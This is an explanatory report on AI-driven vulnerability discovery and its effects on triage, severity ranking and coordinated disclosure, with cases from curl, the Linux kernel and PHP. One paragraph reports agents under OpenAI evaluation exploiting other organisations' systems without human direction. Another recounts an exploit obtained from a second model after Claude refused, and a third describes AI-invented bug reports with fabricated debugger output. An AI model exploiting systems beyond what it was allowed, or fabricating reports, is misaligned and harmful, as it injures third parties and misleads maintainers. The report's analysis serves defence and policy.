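Anthropic says Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considers the rate of false alarms better than human testers' rate, though neither Cloudflare nor Anthropic gives the figure. One in five of Cloudflare's bugs was serious by its own rating, compared with two in three of Mozilla's. Cloudflare and Mozilla evidently count different things as bugs, so their totals can't be compared directly.

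### How much the agents do alone

Companies that report such results differ in how much human help their systems had. Lbath and colleagues therefore rate each system on two scales, autonomy and correctness. They modelled the autonomy scale on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing |
| A1 | Advises a person, who does all the work |
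| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person lays down |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods |

Correctness is the share of delivered results that hold up when someone else checks them. Most results fail this check at C0, where the autonomy level doesn't count, and most pass at C1. C2 requires the accuracy of a human expert, or about 90% where nobody has published a rate for experts. C3 requires the same accuracy on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. The scale doesn't measure how many flaws a system misses.

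In early 2024, language models carried out single steps for people (A2). By June 2025, an agent from the security company XBOW could find and confirm vulnerabilities without help, and the organisations that received its reports judged 72% of 886 to be genuine (A4 at C1). Two months later, an agent for Android apps reached 97% (A4 at C2). Mythos Preview reached A4 at C3 in May 2026. That month, a security firm checked Aikido Attack, a publicly available commercial agent, and judged 96% of its findings to be genuine. Open-weight models reached expert accuracy in October.

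One case reached the highest level of autonomy. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems without human direction. Hugging Face, an AI model host and one of the victims, confirmed this, as did METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems.

The ratings describe the best documented performance, and ordinary use can be much worse. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025. The C3 rating for Mythos Preview rests largely on the 90.6% from Anthropic's own scan, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure. Lbath and colleagues used AI agents to collect and score the evidence, and two of the researchers then checked every step by hand. They agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in 90% of the steps they kept.

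### What outsiders can check

Many of these numbers come from companies that sell the models or tools. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (8 June 2026), Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and in effect telling the public to "trust us". Schneier also found something "fishy" in data that showed so many vulnerabilities and so few patches, and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

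Some evidence supports that last point. A month earlier, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) had cited an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute that found GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, comparable to Mythos. When Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same search system, they caught a fair number of the same bugs, but Mythos Preview stood out at combining several minor flaws into a working attack. Epoch AI, a research group that compared results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, likewise called the model a major advance in building exploits. Mythos Preview's lead seems to have been clearer in building exploits than in finding flaws.

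Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them helps attackers. For many of its findings, it instead publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code, which won't match if even one character has changed. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding, but not that the finding is correct. To judge whether it is correct, outsiders depend on the six firms, which Anthropic hired, and on published fixes and advisories. Mozilla also opened twelve of its bug reports to the public months earlier than usual, though it chose which ones.

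Garrity, of VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's totals with its list of hashes after an update in August. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the list contained only 202. The list also contained 247 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, so Garrity doubted the 91.4% share of real findings that Anthropic was then reporting. The withdrawn entries are weak evidence for that doubt, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to its description changes the hash. In November, however, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings duplicated one another. Anthropic's record-keeping has therefore been unreliable, but nobody has shown that most of the findings are false.

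Garrity also cites curl, whose maintainers received five findings from Mythos Preview and judged one to be a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug, and three false. If 9.4% of findings are false, as in the May scan, three or more out of five would be false less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic has reported findings to 680 projects, so a few results like this would occur by chance, and people are more likely to write about those. The curl case does show that accuracy can be low for one project even when the average is high.

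### What changed in the public records

If AI searches find serious flaws that people had missed, public vulnerability records should show it, regardless of what the models' developers claim. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of CVE records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. The share also rose when they compared only the same issuers and the same types of vulnerability. With the issuers held fixed, the share had been climbing four points a year since 2023, which would have brought it to 50% in 2026. It reached 57%, so the earlier trend leaves about seven points unexplained.

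AI search could plausibly explain a rise in the share of severe flaws, but records that name an AI system as the finder were no more severe than other records from the same issuers. People may also have reported their most serious findings first, as Anthropic does, which would temporarily raise the share even if the flaws were no worse than before.

The number of severe bugs at least ten years old rose 6- to 11-fold, but most of that increase followed the general rise in records. Among bugs whose age is known, the share of old ones grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. AI searches are finding far more bugs of every age, including old ones.

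The change in who finds vulnerabilities is more striking. First-time finders' share of credits fell every year from 2022 to 2025, then jumped to 70%. The number of different finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326. Lbath and colleagues count a finder as first-time if no record since 2018 had credited that name, so an experienced researcher with a new company name would qualify. Such cases probably can't explain why the decline reversed so suddenly, so AI tools remain the likelier cause.

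### What a finding costs

No developer has published a well-supported cost per confirmed finding, but some have given the cost of whole searches. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total. The search found a 27-year-old flaw that could crash any affected machine over the network, along with several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost up to $500 before anyone outside had checked it. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw, among others.

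Cheaper models can also find memory errors. *Revelio*, which confirms suspected errors by making the program crash, used two smaller Claude models to search nine projects for about $300 in total, or between $18 and $46 each. These prices cover the computing but not the wages of the people who check the findings. Anthropic says this human review limits how many findings it can report.

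## Deciding which reports are real and which to fix first

Checking the results of an AI search can cost hundreds of times as much as the search. An AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, according to Contrast Security, which sells security tools. At half an hour per finding, the cost of engineers' review time came to $128,000. Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, quoted these figures in an October talk (Stenberg, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026).

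Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost per genuine finding by dividing the total cost of searching and checking by the number of genuine findings. If 15% of the 3,560 findings were genuine, each would cost about $240. If only 5% were, each would cost about $720. The $315 has little effect on either figure.

### The steps of triage

A triage team first tries to reproduce the flaw, usually by building the affected version and running the reporter's test program. It also searches earlier reports for duplicates. If the flaw is real and new, the team decides whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, judges how severe it is, and finds someone to fix it.

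Bugs and vulnerabilities are often hard to tell apart. In December 2025, curl's developers fixed an error in the code that checks whether a website's security certificate matches its name. If the name began with a dot, curl could accept a certificate it should have rejected. But the internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so an attacker would normally have needed a foothold on the victim's machine or network. The team called it a bug, and the reporter disagreed. In April 2026, the team confirmed a vulnerability one Friday and downgraded it to "just a bug" within a day (Stenberg, *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*).

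Written rules settle some cases in advance. Under curl's disclosure policy, a bug that only lets a malicious server crash the program is probably not a vulnerability, because such a server could already do similar harm by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data.

### Invented reports at curl

From 2019, curl paid bounties for vulnerabilities reported through the platform HackerOne. According to Stenberg, 15.4% of the first 477 reports described real vulnerabilities and 19.4% described other bugs. Almost all the rest were worthless, but the team could usually dismiss them within minutes.

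People were already sending curl convincing reports made up by AI, and in 2025 the number rose sharply. One described a crash that never happened in a function that didn't exist, and included invented output from a debugging tool. Stenberg reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of submissions were made up by AI and only about 5% of all submissions described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. With one genuine vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each one it confirmed. Some of its seven members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

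The curl project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Stenberg suspected that the money attracted many of the junk reports, but bounties alone can't explain why curl received so many. HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful increase in reports to other open-source projects that also paid, such as Ruby and Node.

By the spring, the invented reports had almost disappeared. The confirmed share was back at 15 to 16%, and reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Ending the bounty may have helped, but Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), gave a different reason: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, which supports this explanation because they hadn't all just ended a bounty.

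### Too many good reports

Better reports made triage harder in one respect, because the team could no longer dismiss most of them quickly. In May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received over two months two years earlier (Stenberg, *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). By October, Stenberg estimated that assessing a report took hours to days. Fixing a confirmed flaw was usually quick, so assessment was the main bottleneck.

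The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. At the usual rate of about one a day, some 30 reports might have been waiting when it reopened. Only seven arrived in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability, so finders evidently hadn't saved up their reports (Stenberg, *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*). But the software still had vulnerabilities, and in October curl announced fixes for 22 of them in a single release (Stenberg, 2026).

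One of the 22 was among curl's worst flaws in years. It could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws. The report arrived on 15 September. Despite its heavy load, the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks.

A batch of 45 reports from the same scanner in November was very different. The scanner rated one finding medium and 44 low. Stenberg's team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. So 91% of the reports pointed to something worth fixing, but only 11% described vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently adopted a stricter standard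 for what counts as one.

The team adopted a stricter standard because each CVE record also makes work for others. Stenberg estimates that curl has thirty billion installations, and security teams have to react to every record. Many AI reports combine curl's options in ways that no real program is likely to use. Since 26 October, the project has also asked people to report low and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the "high" level, so most of the work now happens in public. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

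### How the Linux kernel sorts its reports

The Linux kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week about two years ago and five to ten a day by early 2026. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle them, said that most of the new reports were correct, that the team had brought in more maintainers, and that duplicates now arrived daily (Willison, 2026). In May, Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026).

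The people on the list can't judge reports about every part of the kernel, so they pass each one to the maintainers of the affected code, who decide whether the report is correct and how to fix the bug. Once a fix is in a stable version, a separate team decides whether it needs a CVE record. The team issues one for almost any fix that might matter for security, because the kernel runs in everything from phones to power stations and its developers can't know where a given bug will be dangerous.

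This policy saves the kernel's developers from arguing over severity but leaves users to rank the flaws. Kernel versions had around 500 CVE records each for several years, and version 7.2 had more than 1,500. TechSpot reports that the vast majority are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features. Maintainers have also deleted some old drivers and the code for ISDN, an obsolete kind of digital phone line, which together had contained dozens of recorded flaws. Deleting code that nobody needs removes its flaws, so nobody has to rank or repair them.

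### Four ways to rank flaws

An organisation that uses thousands of programs can't study each flaw the way curl's team does, so it usually relies on one or more of four public methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How attackers reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access or help they need, and what they can read, change or disable | A severity score from 0 to 10 |
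| EPSS | The flaw's age, type and product, whether exploit code is public, and data on past attacks | The probability of attacks in the next 30 days |
| CISA's catalogue | Reliable evidence of attacks, a CVE number and a known remedy | Listed or not listed |
| SSVC | Whether attackers use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much the affected system matters | A decision, from "track" to "act" |

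The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures how bad an attack could be, and its basic score doesn't depend on whether anyone is attacking. CVSS has optional fields for current threats and for the user's own systems, but published scores usually leave them out. curl's developers refuse to give CVSS scores because they consider the system broken, so other organisations score curl's flaws.

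The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw, based on the kinds of flaws they have used in the past. It updates its scores daily. The scores don't measure how much damage an attack would do.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists only flaws that attackers have already used. US federal civilian agencies must fix these by a deadline, which can be short. CISA gave agencies three days to fix three flaws in Ubiquiti's network equipment, according to podcast notes by GRC, a software company.

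Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree from Carnegie Mellon University, and CISA uses its own version. If attackers already use a flaw, can automate the attack and gain full control, and a hospital's emergency department depends on the machine, the decision is "act", which means fixing the flaw as soon as possible. If nobody has published an exploit, the attack gives little control and the machine is unimportant, the decision is "track", and the fix can wait for the next routine update. SSVC is the only one of the four that always includes the affected system as a factor, but it doesn't rank flaws that receive the same decision.

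### Choosing 100 of 1,000 flaws

Suppose a company manages computers for other businesses. It knows of 1,000 flaws, each on a different machine, and can fix 100 of them before the end of the year.

| Machines | Flaws | CVSS score | Chance of attack this year | Damage if attacked | Expected harm per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test servers | 120 | 9.8 | 1% | $50,000 | $500 |
| Public websites | 60 | 7.5 | 20% | $200,000 | $40,000 |
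| Payroll systems | 40 | 6.5 | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Office computers | 780 | 5.0 | 1% | $20,000 | $200 |

The expected harm of a flaw is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage. The total for all 1,000 flaws is about $3.4 million.

If the company chooses by severity, it fixes 100 flaws, all on test servers, and prevents $50,000 of expected harm. Choosing by expected harm instead would prevent $3.2 million, because the company would fix every flaw on the public websites and payroll systems.

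The example exaggerates the difference, because real attackers tend to prefer severe flaws. It also assumes that an attack on one machine doesn't spread to others. If a test server held passwords for the payroll systems, an attack on it could cause far more than $50,000 in damage, and its flaws would move up the list.

### When past attacks mislead

The chance of attack is the hardest number to estimate, and AI may make it harder. Attackers have ignored many flaws because exploiting them took too much skilled work for too little gain. A model trained on past attacks therefore rates these flaws as unlikely to be exploited. If AI now makes them easy to exploit, those ratings will be too low until the model has been trained on enough new attacks to correct them.

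Suppose the chance of attack on a test server in the example is really 50% instead of 1%. Each of those flaws then carries $25,000 of expected harm, more than a flaw on a payroll system. The best list would contain the 60 website flaws and 40 of those on test servers, and would prevent $3.4 million of expected harm. The list based on the outdated 1% would prevent $3.2 million, and the severity list $2.5 million. The severity list would prevent more than the outdated one only if the true chance were above 64%. With these numbers, using even a very wrong estimate prevents more harm than using none, but the company would believe that the flaws it left on test servers carried $60,000 of expected harm, when the true figure was $3 million.

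Severity ratings can go out of date too. Stenberg's team rated September's serious flaw "high" instead of "critical" because a successful attack needed an upload of roughly the right size and a particular arrangement of the program's memory, which differs from system to system. Working out these details for many systems takes patience and skill, which AI may supply. But the victim also has to upload data to the attacker's server, and better tools don't change that. When a team rates a flaw as unlikely to be exploited, it should note whether the obstacle is the effort required or something the attacker can't control.

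Flaws that attackers exploit before publication have no score, so no ranking could have included PHP2Shell when the attacks on it began. CISA's catalogue also lags because it requires evidence of attacks. CISA confirmed attacks on Copy Fail two days after the details were published.

Comparing each month's EPSS scores with the attacks that followed would show whether EPSS still predicts attacks well. If attackers increasingly use flaws with very low scores, its predictions are getting worse. Until that comparison is available, a team could reserve part of its capacity for fixing flaws on exposed and important machines, even when those flaws have low scores.

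### The public catalogues under load

These methods depend on two public catalogues. The CVE Program, which the non-profit MITRE runs with US government funding, assigns the identifiers. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then adds details such as a CVSS score and a list of affected products. Many scanning tools use that list to find which machines have a flaw.

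The CVE Program shares its work with hundreds of companies and projects that issue their own records. For curl, getting a CVE number takes a single automated request. The NVD's staff have no such help with analysis, and in early 2024 they fell far behind. In March 2025, NIST said they were again working at about their old speed, but submissions had risen by 32% in 2024 and the backlog was still growing. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every record. It now prioritises flaws in CISA's catalogue, in software the federal government uses, and in software it classes as critical.

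That is a reasonable form of triage, but it leaves gaps. A small business may depend on a program that no federal agency uses. If the issuer provides no score or product list either, the business's scanner may miss the flaw. The number of new records has more than doubled since 2025, so these gaps have probably grown.

The CVE Program has its own weak points. In April 2025, its funding nearly lapsed before CISA extended MITRE's contract. Disputes can also be slow. The reporter of curl's certificate bug asked MITRE to overrule the project, and Stenberg received the complaint on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked for curl's reasons again in May and June, got much the same answer each time, and sided with curl on 24 June, 134 days later. The delay harmed nobody because the developers had fixed the bug before the dispute began. A single case can't show whether the load caused the delay.

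The appeals process also limits how much a project can ignore. Stenberg's team considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but if curl refuses to issue a CVE record for a real vulnerability, someone else can.

### Filters and whom they shut out

A project can reduce its load by asking more of reporters. Stenberg asks for a short explanation in the reporter's own words, a program that triggers the flaw and, if possible, a patch. Someone has to write the triggering program anyway, because the developers need it to check their fix.

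Requiring a working test would stop many invented reports if the project runs it automatically instead of trusting the output a reporter pastes in. The requirement is less effective against today's reports, because AI now writes such tests easily. It also shuts out people who notice something wrong while using a program but can't write code. Flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a missing permission check, are harder to demonstrate automatically.

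Requiring a patch with each report would exclude even more people, including skilled testers who don't know the project's code. But code is easier to screen than prose. About 200 automated checks run on every change proposed to curl, and no developer needs to look at a change until it passes. Vulnerability reports have no equivalent checks. Stenberg therefore encourages patches but doesn't require them, and he considers a patch useful even if it is only 80% right.

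Some people have suggested that the project charge reporters an entry fee and refund it for good reports. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments would create more work and the fee would deter some people with genuine findings. Filtering by reputation could also exclude genuine findings, because honest newcomers, who now earn most of the credits in CVE records, start with no reputation. Bad reporters can get around the filter by opening new accounts.

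The supply of real findings didn't shrink after curl dropped its bounty. The project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about twelve per year before the surge. Dropping the bounty could have driven away skilled finders who relied on the income. One person, Harry Sintonen, had earned 25 of the first 69 bounties. For a project as well known as curl, money no longer seems necessary to attract reports, though a little-known project might still need it.

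## Reporting thousands of flaws without arming attackers

Coordinated disclosure is meant to get a vulnerability fixed before attackers learn of it. It works best when finders report only a few flaws at a time.

### How coordinated disclosure works

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. A deadline starts to run, usually 90 days from the report.
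3. The maintainers confirm the flaw, then write and test a patch. They may share it in secret with companies that distribute the software, so that those companies can prepare their own updates.
4. On an agreed day, the maintainers and distributors release the patch with a short notice and a CVE record.
5. The finder gives users time to install the patch before publishing the technical details. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, normally waits 30 days.

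The maintainers get time to write a working fix, and users hear about the flaw when they can act on it. The finder gets public credit. If the maintainers miss the deadline, the finder can publish anyway, so that users can at least protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature.

Without a deadline, maintainers have little reason to put a secret flaw ahead of the problems their users complain about. For example, in 2024 a PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the two PHP2Shell flaws while fixing a problem from an outside audit, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team drew up several fixes, but one would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to knock servers offline, and a third required changes to thousands of extensions (Constantin, *A structural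 failure*, 2026). The work stalled for months at a time because the team decided by consensus, feared choosing wrongly and knew of no way to exploit the flaw.

No outsider had reported the flaw, so the team had no deadline. The first outside report came in August 2026, and the team released a fix 71 days later. We can't credit the deadline alone, because the new reports also included proof that attackers could use the flaw to run code on a server.

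### Why secrecy depends on rare rediscovery

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't find the flaw themselves. Converting RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year to other periods requires an assumption, and the simplest is a constant hazard: as long as nobody else has found the flaw, the chance that someone finds it tomorrow is the same every day. With a hazard of h per year, the chance of rediscovery within t years is

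P = 1 − e^(−ht).

A chance of 5.7% in one year means that h = −ln(0.943), or about 0.0587. Ninety days are 0.247 years, so the chance during a standard embargo is

1 − e^(−0.0587 × 0.247) ≈ 1.4%.

If independent searching raises the hazard fifty-fold, h becomes about 2.93, and the chance is

1 − e^(−2.93 × 0.247) ≈ 51%.

Multiplying 1.4% by 50 gives about 72%, but this counts a flaw twice if two people rediscover it. The table applies the formula to shorter embargoes.

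| Length of embargo | Chance at RAND's rate | At ten times the rate | At fifty times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 4.7% | 21% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |

Nobody has measured the current rate, and fifty is only an illustration. The hazard is probably not constant. It should jump when a new model comes out and many people point it at the same code, then fall once they finish. It also differs between flaws, since an easy one in a popular program attracts more finders than an obscure one. A second finder may be another researcher who reports the flaw, which does no harm.

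Even RAND's low rediscovery rate matters when one finder reports flaws in bulk. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 projects. If all of them had stayed unpublished for 90 days, a 1.4% chance of rediscovery for each would mean about 23 rediscoveries, and a 51% chance would mean more than 800.

Public records don't yet show embargoes failing on that scale. Lbath and colleagues examined the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures, along with public data on exploits, and found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack. This is evidence against a general collapse, but the records don't include how many people secretly knew about each flaw, so the hazard could have risen a good deal without the records showing it.

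### How the PHP embargo broke

PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. If a request hit that limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data in memory and later treat it as valid. On one common type of server, an attacker could exploit this without logging in.

In August 2026, three parties reported the same flaw within 13 days. A researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI reported the underlying flaw the same day. According to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, Wiz, a cloud security company, found the flaw on 19 August with its own tool and models from Google and OpenAI, and reported it on 24 August. OpenAI reported further ways to attack it on 18 September.

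The three finders were not entirely separate, because Calif was auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted models. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, describes OpenAI and Wiz as verifying Calif's discovery, whereas the PHP Foundation says OpenAI's report was independent. Even if Calif and OpenAI count as one finder, Wiz found the flaw eight days after their reports. At RAND's rate, the chance of rediscovery within eight days is about 0.13%. But people know about this case because it was so serious, so it can't represent vulnerabilities in general.

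The developers planned to release the patches on 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the CVE numbers of the two flaws began to circulate on forums and social media, with the wrong release time and an inflated severity score but no technical details. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*).

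The PHP project announced that evening that urgent patches were coming and moved the release forward by a day. Constantin explains that it didn't publish the patches immediately because distributors were still preparing their packages, and many users would have had no easy way to update. Around half an hour after the announcement, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against several targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the PHP Foundation says they helped others develop exploits faster. Some website owners took their sites offline until they could install the patches.

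The leak can't explain the first sign of an attack. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that Amazon detected the attempt of 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers leaked. Amazon couldn't determine whether the attempt would have worked against real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). The attacker may have found the flaw independently or heard about it from someone who knew the secret.

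Sharing a patch with distributors helps users but increases the risk of a leak. If 50 organisations know a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that attempts to exploit PHP2Shell became widespread soon after the patches came out. The October repair was also incomplete, according to the same article, and PHP's developers fixed the rest in November along with other critical flaws.

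### When a small clue is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, argues that attackers no longer need a leak as detailed as Calif's video. In August, Madhavapeddy publicly proposed a fix for a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software. The flaw let visitors request files outside the folder a website was supposed to share. Willison quotes Madhavapeddy as saying probes for this kind of flaw reached the website within about ten minutes. Discussing such a fix normally takes a few days, and releasing it takes a week or two.

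Madhavapeddy then tested how much an attacker would need to know. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused to help, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute from a vague description, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

The timing of the probes may have been a coincidence, because automated scanners try this well-known trick on websites all the time. The test with DeepSeek is stronger evidence. It shows that a hint can replace most of the search by narrowing it from a whole program to a few files or one kind of mistake. Madhavapeddy's remedy is faster patching and releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

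Open-source projects can hardly avoid giving attackers hints, because anyone can read a change to their code as soon as it is published. Even an advance warning such as PHP's, which gives administrators time to prepare, shows attackers where to look.

Linux kernel developers have gone further and largely given up secrecy for flaws that AI finds. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds proposed treating any such flaw as public, reasoning that a bug someone can find with ordinary AI tools "pretty much by definition IS NOT SECRET". Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, agreed, mainly because the security list kept receiving the same bugs from different people. Kroah-Hartman still wanted to keep complete instructions for triggering a flaw private.

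In *Documentation*, a reply in the same email thread, Peisach (2026) objected that even when anyone could find a flaw, few people have, and publishing it draws the attention of many who would never have looked. Peisach also asked whether the rule could be temporary, since a program has a finite number of bugs.

The Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs* now says that anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public", even if they have valid reasons to think otherwise. The rule was added to the documentation for Linux 7.1 because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

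Torvalds and Peisach disagree about how likely an attacker is to have the flaw already. If an attacker almost certainly has it, secrecy only delays the fix. If the chance is 5%, publishing before a patch exists usually gives attackers a flaw they didn't have. Duplicate reports suggest that the chance is high for easily found kernel bugs, but they provide little evidence about flaws that took a restricted model and a skilled team to find, which the rule treats the same way.

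### Thousands of reports from one finder

A company that reports thousands of flaws has to avoid overwhelming the people who receive them. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team closed 106 reports between July and mid-October as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, and still had a backlog. Long waits also threaten secrecy. Daubois asks reporters who have heard nothing not to post a public reminder, because that would reveal the bug before a fix exists.

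Once the outside firms have confirmed Claude's findings, Anthropic decides which maintainers to contact, and when, based on how severe the findings are and how many reports the maintainers already have (Anthropic, 2026). Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Others have asked for findings before the firms check them, which saves time if a project can test reports quickly itself.

Reporting flaws more slowly spares maintainers, but the unreported flaws stay in the software. Suppose Anthropic has 90 findings for a project that can handle 15 a month. If it sends 15 immediately and 15 more each month, the last group goes out after five months. By then, the chance that someone else has found a given flaw in that group is about 2% at RAND's rediscovery rate and about 71% at fifty times that rate. Pacing works best if the most dangerous findings go first, but reviewers and maintainers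 often disagree with the model's severity ratings, so the order will contain mistakes.

The hashes that Anthropic publishes for its findings also leave a dated record of what it knew. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, the public list shows only the hash and the date Anthropic added it. After Anthropic sends the report, the list also shows the severity ratings and the discovery date. The project's name, the type of flaw and the original text appear only when the disclosure period ends.

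Attackers can't work backwards from a hash to the text. They could guess a very short text, such as a project's name, by hashing every likely name and looking for a match. Anthropic's text includes the full description of the flaw, its location in the code and the steps to reproduce it, so the exact text is practically impossible to guess.

A matching hash proves that Anthropic had this exact text by the time it published the hash. An outside copy of the list from that day confirms the date without relying on Anthropic's own records. The hash can settle a later argument over whether the company knew about a flaw before an attack and how long it took to report it. It doesn't prove that Anthropic found the flaw on the date it states, or that it published a hash for every flaw it found.

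### Changing the deadline or the report

A shorter deadline leaves less time for others to rediscover a flaw, but also less time to repair it. PHP's developers needed 71 days to fix two flaws, although several people worked on them full time and eventually through weekends. A deadline that suits one report can be harmful when it applies separately to each of a hundred. Suppose a team that fixes 15 flaws a month receives 100 reports on the same day. By a 90-day deadline it has fixed about 45, and the finder can publish the other 55 without patches. With a 30-day deadline, the finder can publish 85.

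The Linux kernel project avoids this problem by setting a deadline only after a fix is finished. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says developers may hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that large users can test it and prepare to install it. Nobody has to publish an unfixed flaw on a set date, but developers also face no outside pressure to finish the fix, so a bug like PHP's could stall there just as long.

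Releasing fixes in batches lets users update only once. It also lets developers repair related flaws together, and PHP's team uses AI to spot reports with the same cause. But a finished fix has to wait for the slowest one in the batch, and a single leak can expose all the flaws. Batching reports is less useful when different people have to fix the flaws. The kernel's developers ask for separate messages because the maintainers of different parts won't all work on the flaws at the same time.

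Finders can also attach a patch, which the kernel's developers encourage. They say a tested fix saves a lot of time even if it's wrong, because it helps them understand the bug. AI makes such patches easy to write, but someone who knows the program still has to judge them. Another patch wouldn't have settled PHP's dispute in 2024, because the team already had several fixes and couldn't choose between them.

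Maintainers sometimes release a fix without saying that it concerns security. Of the 97 findings that Anthropic knew to be patched in May, nine had no public identifier, and Anthropic said that maintainers had fixed some of the flaws without publishing an advisory. A silent fix attracts less attention, at least from people who don't read code. But attackers can use AI to search new changes for signs of a repaired flaw, and silence will hide less from them as AI gets better at reading changes. Users who think an update is routine may put off installing it, and distributors that add only security fixes to old versions may leave it out altogether.

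Some identifiers are missing because of delays in issuing them. The maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to online storage, received more than 40 security reports in one month, compared with about 20 in the project's first ten years. Willison reports that GitHub, which issues the project's CVE numbers, was taking three to four weeks to assign one, up from two or three days. The maintainer had to release fixes marked "CVE-PENDING" to avoid leaving users exposed while waiting for a number.

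### Laws that require early reporting

Governments can require a company to report a flaw to them before a patch exists. China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, require makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The ministry passes the reports to a centre under the police ministry and to the national computer emergency team. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

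A company that takes 71 days to fix a flaw, as PHP's developers did, would have to report it to the Chinese government 69 days before its users could install a patch. A government can use that time to protect its own networks or to attack others. As AI finds more flaws, the government's collection of reports becomes more valuable, because each report adds a flaw that few defenders elsewhere know about.

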